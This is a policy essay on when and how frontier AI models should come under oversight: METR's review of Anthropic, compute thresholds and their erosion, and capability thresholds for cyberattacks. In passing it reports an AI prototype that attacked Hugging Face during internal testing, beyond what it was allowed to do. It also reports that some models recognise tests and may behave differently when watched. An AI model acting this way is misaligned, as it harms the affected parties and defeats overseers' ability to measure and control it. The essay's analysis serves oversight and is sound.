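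The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

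METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

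Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider with only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

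METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has since found that it had met its own research-acceleration threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. The evaluators had no power to slow the research in the meantime, and a public warning that late is of limited use when models improve this quickly.

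Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can still examine the benchmark data behind one main conclusion, the estimate of a doubled pace, but they can check much less of the other, METR's judgement about the future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

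Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but defended the redactions as a way to avoid speeding up competitors. This is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing methods for faster progress would speed up the race that worries METR. But a company could use the same argument to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot tell which it is doing.

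Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. That would give legislators the evidence without Anthropic's consent, but only once and after the fact. A permanent duty to share such evidence with a regulator in confidence would make it available sooner. A second team of evaluators could also examine the same material and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Either arrangement would let others check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors, but the public would still have to trust the people who saw the evidence.

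### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on interviews need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

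Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, because a company that admits evaluators still needs rules about what they receive. Even so, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A law could reduce the uncertainty by naming a secure channel where staff may give an authorised evaluator any relevant information without risking dismissal. This would also make it easier for a company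 to show that someone had shared information outside the channel.

### Before public release

Shortly before release, the overseer can receive a finished or nearly finished model, along with the developer's own test results and safeguards. It can try to make the model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and see whether the safeguards prevent this. It can then advise the developer to strengthen the safeguards, or can delay the release if the law allows. Most existing government testing happens at this point, when the model is complete enough to test but the public does not yet have access to it.

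A check before release misses whatever happened during internal use and can miss problems that later updates introduce. The cost to the developer is mainly lost sales, since its researchers can keep working during the check.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill that would have required access to models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September 2026, the day Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord.

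In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a shorter period. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release to a new American standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis based the proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency.

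The Council on Foreign Relations essay *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a policy expert, supports the general idea but identifies several difficulties. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so a new body would need guaranteed access. If the industry paid for the tests, the body could face the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies that rated their own clients' products before the 2008 financial crisis. The body would also become a prime target for spies seeking to steal AI models, because it would hold unreleased ones from every leading company.

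The same essay warns that a one-time certificate is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. Longer reviews do not solve this problem, so the regulator would need either another review after each important change or some continuing access.

### After release or an incident

After release, an overseer can receive incident reports, complaints and records of how people use the model. It can investigate, require a repair, fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, and injured people can sue. This is the only stage at which anyone can directly observe the model's effects on society, including the effects of uses that no tester imagined. Oversight that begins here also imposes the least on developers that cause no trouble. Withdrawing a model can be very expensive for a developer, however, since customers may have built their work around it.

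The main weakness is that some harm, possibly irreversible, will already have happened. A regulator may also never hear of a near miss.

Serious incidents can happen before a model is released. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a duty to report serious incidents would have applied before OpenAI had a product to regulate, if the duty covered internal models. Amodei's framework would require companies to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators. Such reporting would let regulators learn about internal use without approving every model in advance.

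Some oversight at this stage needs no new law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them. But both he and Mowshowitz reject the idea that liability alone can ensure safety.

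### A voluntary accord and a proposed law

The White House accord does not tie oversight to any one of these points. A company could choose to apply the accord's four layers of internal and outside checks from training onwards. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and it originally had no dates.

On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

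| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee that checks compliance | End of January 2027 |

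The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they do not specify how much an auditor will see. Stan points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor in December, give it only documents about released models and still meet its commitment. The companies must also announce their plan for safety controls a month before the standards for those controls are due, so an auditor hired in December may at first have no agreed standard to audit against.

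Amodei's proposed law would reach further into a model's life and would give the government power to enforce it. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. His five principles would take effect at different points:

| Principle | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | At the start of training and of internal use, as well as at release |
| Testing and auditing | Before release, with power to block internal training too |
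| Embedded evaluators | Continuously |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Between finishing a model and using it to improve the next |
| Pacing the frontier | Before training or release, if safety has not kept up with capability |

Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process before it blocks a model, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions like those Anthropic complained about in June. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Karpf objects generally that Amodei favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage, since it already does much of what the government would require of its competitors. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but the power to block models and the longer waiting period would restrict Anthropic much more than its current practices do.

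OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh observes that they specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The two companies thus agree that oversight should begin before a model's release, but only Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a law that could stop a training run. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation in the Senate, though Trump could veto it.

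## Training compute as the trigger

A trigger based on training compute can start oversight before a model exists, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have based rules on it. But training compute may no longer be a good way to identify the models people worry about, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute.

### How developers count it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in pretraining, the computers perform about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. This gives a simple approximation:

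C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the EU threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would raise the total to 9.6 × 10^25, still just below the American threshold.

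An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need almost 13 weeks to train the model above, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method of counting operations, but they think the details matter little because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20% difference in the count equals less than two months of growth.

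Whether to count the second stage of training matters more. Reinforcement learning at this stage uses compute both to generate a model's attempts at a task and to learn from them. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this stage out. They wrote that training after pretraining usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that customers often modify a model many times after buying access, so recounting each time would be impractical. The EU took the opposite view, and the preamble to its AI Act counts all compute meant to improve a model before release.

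The case for leaving reinforcement learning out of the compute total weakened quickly. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI, writing with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, reported that compute for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems in steps, had been growing tenfold every three to five months. That growth rate cannot last, since it would multiply the compute by about a thousand in a year. But if reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pretraining, the total for the model above would double to 4.8 × 10^25.

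Reinforcement learning can also improve a model much more per operation than pretraining. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% to the compute already used to train it. Epoch AI reports that the score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. A simple total of training compute counts every operation equally, so it would have risen by less than 10% despite the large improvement.

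### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators chose compute for practical reasons. A developer has to reserve chips and plan a large training run in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before it starts. The total is a single number that is easy to calculate. Reaching a high total is expensive, so the law doesn't apply to most startups and universities. A data centre company that owns the chips could also, in principle, confirm the figure without seeing the model.

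Compute is also related to danger, though only indirectly. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, following regular patterns called scaling laws. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they pursue unintended goals. Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will normally get a weaker model.

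They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless, and some trained with little may be dangerous. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and investigate the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The regulator could impose some precautions based on compute alone, provided it could lift them later if they proved unnecessary.

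This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is crude. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. But the filter has to catch nearly all dangerous models, because a model below the threshold may never get the tests that would reveal the danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, and that the relationship between compute and risk would probably change gradually. Their point about purpose holds only while the most capable models stay above the threshold.

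### How algorithmic progress wears the line down

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and tests on one numerical scale, which allows comparison between models that never took the same tests. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

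If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C₀ / g^t

With g at 6, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It will drop below the EU's line after about 15 months. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years | Time until a 10^26 capability needs only 10^25 |
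|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

The arithmetic may exaggerate how fast small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If most progress is like this, much smaller runs would gain less than the largest ones, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly than the table suggests.

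But progress could also accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. Sixfold annual gains multiply efficiency by 36 in two years. If AI let developers make the same gains in one year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 in under eight months.

Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that the compute used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold about every 19 months. A law with such a threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, while better methods let some very capable models stay below the threshold.

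### How many models pass each line

The number of covered models matters because someone has to read each model's reports or test it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above the higher one. The count above the lower threshold would grow three- to tenfold in less than four years, and the count above the higher one at least twentyfold.

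Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that a regulator using a fixed compute threshold would have to deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. It expected its figures to be too low for thresholds well below the frontier, because developers publish less about their smaller models and its database includes only notable models.

The public data are now too incomplete to show whether these forecasts are on track. As of 2 December 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 1,102 notable models, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 94 times the EU threshold and more than nine times the American one. But about half of the notable models had no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The number of models known to exceed a threshold is therefore a minimum, provided the estimates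 are right.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need, and that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms as well as more compute.

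McCandlish concluded that a regulation with a compute threshold of 10^26 as its only test could miss some powerful models. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish posted a clarification saying the total also includes reinforcement learning. The models would therefore fall below the threshold whether or not reinforcement learning is counted.

The figures surprised people who study training compute closely. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold. After the disclosure, he thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less than 10^26. A regulator relying on the best public estimates could have wrongly placed these models above the threshold.

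This is strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because it missed models that any version of frontier oversight should examine. It is weaker evidence against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic expects that lower threshold to cover more of its models, so some of them must have used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Despite the disclosure, McCandlish still describes compute as an important foundation of AI research and development. Finding a more efficient training method takes many experiments, and these need chips even if the final training run is modest. A single model's compute total leaves out these experiments, so a company's whole supply of compute may now be a better indicator of its abilities than the size of any single run.

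### Which duties would still apply

A developer can fall under California's law even if some of its models are below the threshold, because the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement concerned "most" of its models, and Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, those models would bring Anthropic under the law.

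But some duties attach to the company and others to the particular model. The American laws so far deal mainly with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares California, New York and Illinois. Suppose that a large developer has trained model A with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and model B, separately, with 8 × 10^25. Under a law built like California's, its duties would be roughly these:

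| Duty | Developer with A and B | Developer with only B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Applies to the company | None |
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Must cover A | None |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | A only | None |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | A only | None |
| Report serious incidents | A only | None |

The company could also apply its safety plan to B, which might be easier for a developer with one set of procedures. But it could release B without the report, even if B were more capable than A. Employees would keep their legal protection in either case, so one could still warn the state that B was dangerous. A newcomer that reached the frontier efficiently, without ever training a model like A, would have none of these duties.

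Whether the law covers B also depends on how the developer made it. The Californian total includes any further training that a developer applies to an earlier model. If the developer had made B by continuing to train A, B's total would include A's 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the law would cover both models. It would cover only A if the developer had trained B from scratch.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a company covered by California's law can have an incident that the law doesn't require it to report. OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer under the law's definition, given the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. That may be only part of the explanation, because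 a reporting threshold can also depend on the amount of harm, and this attack did little damage.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks the state should have kept his original one, SB 1047. That bill would have imposed heavier duties, but it also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the prototype that drove the attack was below that threshold, SB 1047 would not have covered it either.

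### Computing that the total leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", which often takes much less compute than teaching it the same things from raw text. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Frontier developers now commonly use the method to make models that are cheaper to run.

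Suppose a student model has 130 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Its teacher has a trillion active parameters and makes a prediction for each of the same tokens. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's predictions take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as the student's own training. If the law counted these predictions, the student's total would be 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. If the law also counted the compute used to train the teacher, the total would be many times higher.

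Counting all of a teacher model's training compute towards the models distilled from it would overstate what some of them can do. A developer might distil a frontier model into a small program that transcribes speech on a phone, and the program would have an enormous compute total but little of the frontier model's ability. The developer would also have to divide the teacher's compute somehow among all its students.

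Epoch AI identifies other gaps in how training compute is counted. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and for Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this compute, but the rescinded American order did not. Developers also build reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A better reward model can make that training much more effective, but the usual totals exclude the compute used to build it.

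Training compute also excludes the compute that a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem if it can write out more steps first. With 200 billion active parameters, each new token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, so a million tokens of reasoning take about 4 × 10^17. That is one sixty-millionth of the model's training total, so adding it would make no practical difference, even though the extra reasoning might let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

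Customers usually decide how long a model reasons and which tools it can use, after the developer has finished counting the training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to other software, without further training. The number of copies also matters, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but the training compute is the same whether a company runs one agent or 700.

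### Lowering, moving or supplementing the line

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that 10^26 is the wrong number. Anthropic supported it as a starting point when it backed California's law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. The change would put more of Anthropic's own models under oversight. McCandlish said it might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do, but this is a guess, since Anthropic cannot see their figures.

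The technology investor David Sacks objects that a lower threshold would eventually cover more than frontier developers. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that defined frontier models by a 10^25 threshold. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast of up to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028 gives the warning some support, although a few large companies could account for many of them. A company-size test, which Anthropic's reference to large developers implies, would exempt most startups.

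The burden of a lower threshold depends on what it triggers. Covering 300 models would be tolerable if each developer only had to notify a regulator, but much harder to justify if the government had to approve each model. Anthropic's June proposals did include a government power to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026).

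Lowering the threshold once would also help only temporarily. If methods improve sixfold each year, a tenfold cut offsets 15 months of progress. By September 2027, a 10^25 threshold adopted in June 2026 would exclude models as capable as those a 10^26 threshold excluded when Anthropic made the proposal. Legislators could instead let an agency revise the number each year, or publish a schedule of changes in advance so that developers could plan around it.

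It is not obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. It should fall as models need less compute to help somebody make a biological weapon, if the aim is to catch every model that can, but rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to examine models more powerful than any that people have experience with. According to Heim and Koessler, better methods favour lowering the threshold, while evidence that the covered models are safe, or a growing number of small developers above the threshold, favours raising it.

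A threshold that kept falling would eventually reach developers that nobody meant to regulate. Suppose that training with 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the two thresholds that SB 1047 combined. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, then after three years the same ability would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and, at unchanged prices, cost less than $500,000. Many startups and university laboratories could afford that. By then, no compute threshold could cover the dangerous models without also covering many ordinary ones.

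A threshold that rises with the largest training run so far avoids this growth in numbers. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. They forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a small agency to examine properly. But a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. The rule would also have failed the test posed by Anthropic's disclosure. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25, so it would miss nearly all the models that a 10^26 threshold misses.

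Regulators could also adjust the total for better methods, producing what researchers call effective compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP using methods six times as efficient as last year's would count as 5.4 × 10^26, well above the American threshold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw total but much harder to measure. Developers would have to tell the regulator how efficient their methods were, and those methods are among their most valuable secrets.

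Most defenders would therefore combine compute with other criteria. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or user numbers, to catch the most widely used. McCandlish wants rules to consider both what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI suggests regulating whole organisations, which would avoid arguments over what counts towards one model's compute total. California's government has moved in this direction. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its experts recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use.

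Combined with a second test, a compute threshold would still serve its best purpose, giving the regulator notice before a model exists. A company planning a run of 10^27 FLOP could alert the regulator months ahead, and the second test could catch an efficient model that stayed below the threshold. If the second test measured ability, however, the regulator could apply it only once the model existed.

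## Measured capability as the trigger

A trigger based on measured capability brings a model under oversight because of what it can do in tests, so a developer cannot avoid oversight by training efficiently. Legislators could set the threshold at a dangerous ability, a set distance from the best existing models, or a score on a general measure of ability. In each case, somebody has to choose the tests, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and interpret results near the threshold.

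### Absolute thresholds for a named danger

An absolute threshold describes an ability that would be dangerous however capable other models were. The if-then commitments in companies' safety plans work this way. The developer describes the ability, chooses proxy tests for it, runs them, and judges whether the results match the description. If they do, the stricter duties begin. If a law set the threshold, a state institute could run the tests and an agency could judge the results.

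The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices simulate a core part of an attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 4 out of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 out of another 40 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 10% to 25%. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from slightly below zero to about 31 percentage points, so the model may have given no help or a great deal.

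At present the developer usually makes the final judgement on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini and decided that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold in any of the three dangers it tracks. Someone who knows only that verdict cannot tell how close the models came.

### Harmonising the companies' thresholds

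Companies also describe the same danger differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds for cyberattacks in three companies' safety plans:

| Company and date of plan | Threshold for cyberattacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
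| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | What the model can do |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Attacks many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | What the model can do |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Not applicable |

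A model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google's if it could automate attacks but only a few trusted customers could use it, because the added harm might then be small. Anthropic had earlier put off defining a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its plan, though it continued to test for cyber ability.

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could check, while any company could set a stricter one. Otherwise, they argue, a company with a loose threshold puts pressure on its competitors to loosen theirs. To compare the existing thresholds, they translate each one into expected harm. For each type of attack, the yearly harm is:

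E = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. They calculate E with and without AI and add up the differences for all types of attack. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface and lower if the developer restricts access. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

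Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 3% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $300 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 5%, the harm rises to $1 billion, an increase of $700 million. Limiting the model to approved customers, with an exposure factor of 0.1, would cut the added harm to $70 million.

The chance that a complex attack succeeds can rise quickly because every stage must succeed. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. If the chance at each stage rises to 60%, the whole attack works about 8% of the time.

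The real calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It compares the added harm with $1 billion, a figure from Californian and New York law. Under the central assumptions, a developer of a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to stay below that figure. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

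That number is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs as illustrations, including how well access restrictions are assumed to work. The $1 billion in the law also refers to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Their more robust conclusion is that public access would exceed the benchmark even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. Judging whether restricted access would be safe enough requires evidence that mostly does not exist yet, such as how often criminals pass identity checks or get round monitoring.

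### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber thresholds, each with stronger evidence of danger than the one before. The lowest uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model would need enhanced safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws without human help and, above that, breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish.

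| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Whole attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

They prefer a threshold of zero to one such as 5% because they would have to defend choosing 5%, while the first completed attack marks a visible change. They also say this threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm were wrong. That makes it more robust, but it also means those estimates did little to determine where the threshold should be.

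The statistical rule is meant to avoid relying on a single lucky attempt, but it does not rule that out. They would apply the threshold only when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, and with the method they name, this happens whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

Whether a model crosses the line therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number in advance so that a developer could not choose a convenient one later. Requiring the lower end of a model's interval to exceed 5% would prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. Mythos Preview would still cross the line, but GPT-5.5, whose interval runs from about 3% to 56%, would not.

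The lowest threshold no longer separates many frontier models. By December 2026, two newer OpenAI models had solved AISI's simulated network with no planted weaknesses. The main choice now is where to set the higher thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that automated systems have found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which they consider enough to meet the second threshold for that kind of target.

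For biological weapons, they propose no number because they found the evidence too thin to support one. The method still shows which evidence is missing. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can at least estimate its present cost, but biological attacks are rare, which makes a similar estimate harder. A law could instead describe the threshold in words, but applying it would require more judgement.

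### Test-time computing and test recognition

A model's test result depends on how much computing power testers let it use. According to Anterola and colleagues, AISI found that performance on the 32-step attack improved by up to 59% when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount.

Suppose a model completes an attack 5% of the time with 10 million tokens, 20% with 100 million and 35% with a billion. If the legal threshold is 25% and the test allows 100 million tokens, the model falls below the threshold. The same model would exceed it if a criminal group paid for a billion tokens. A fixed token limit lets regulators compare models fairly, but they would have to raise it as computing became cheaper.

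Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. A high score on a difficult task is still good evidence of capability, since a model can't complete an attack that is beyond its abilities, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to draw it out. A capability trigger is therefore better at confirming that a model is above the threshold than at showing that it is below.

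### Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for automated AI research on the pace of progress, because such research does not harm anyone directly. They would measure progress, establish the previous trend and check whether a new model breaks from it. They think this approach fits the wording that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already use.

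In November 2026 Anthropic found that it had met its research-acceleration threshold but that its newest model had not. Both findings can be true, since a company's pace of research also depends on its staff, its computing power and the other models it uses. A law would therefore need to specify which finding triggers a duty, because one based on the company's pace would apply to Anthropic, but one based on a particular model's capability would not apply to its newest model.

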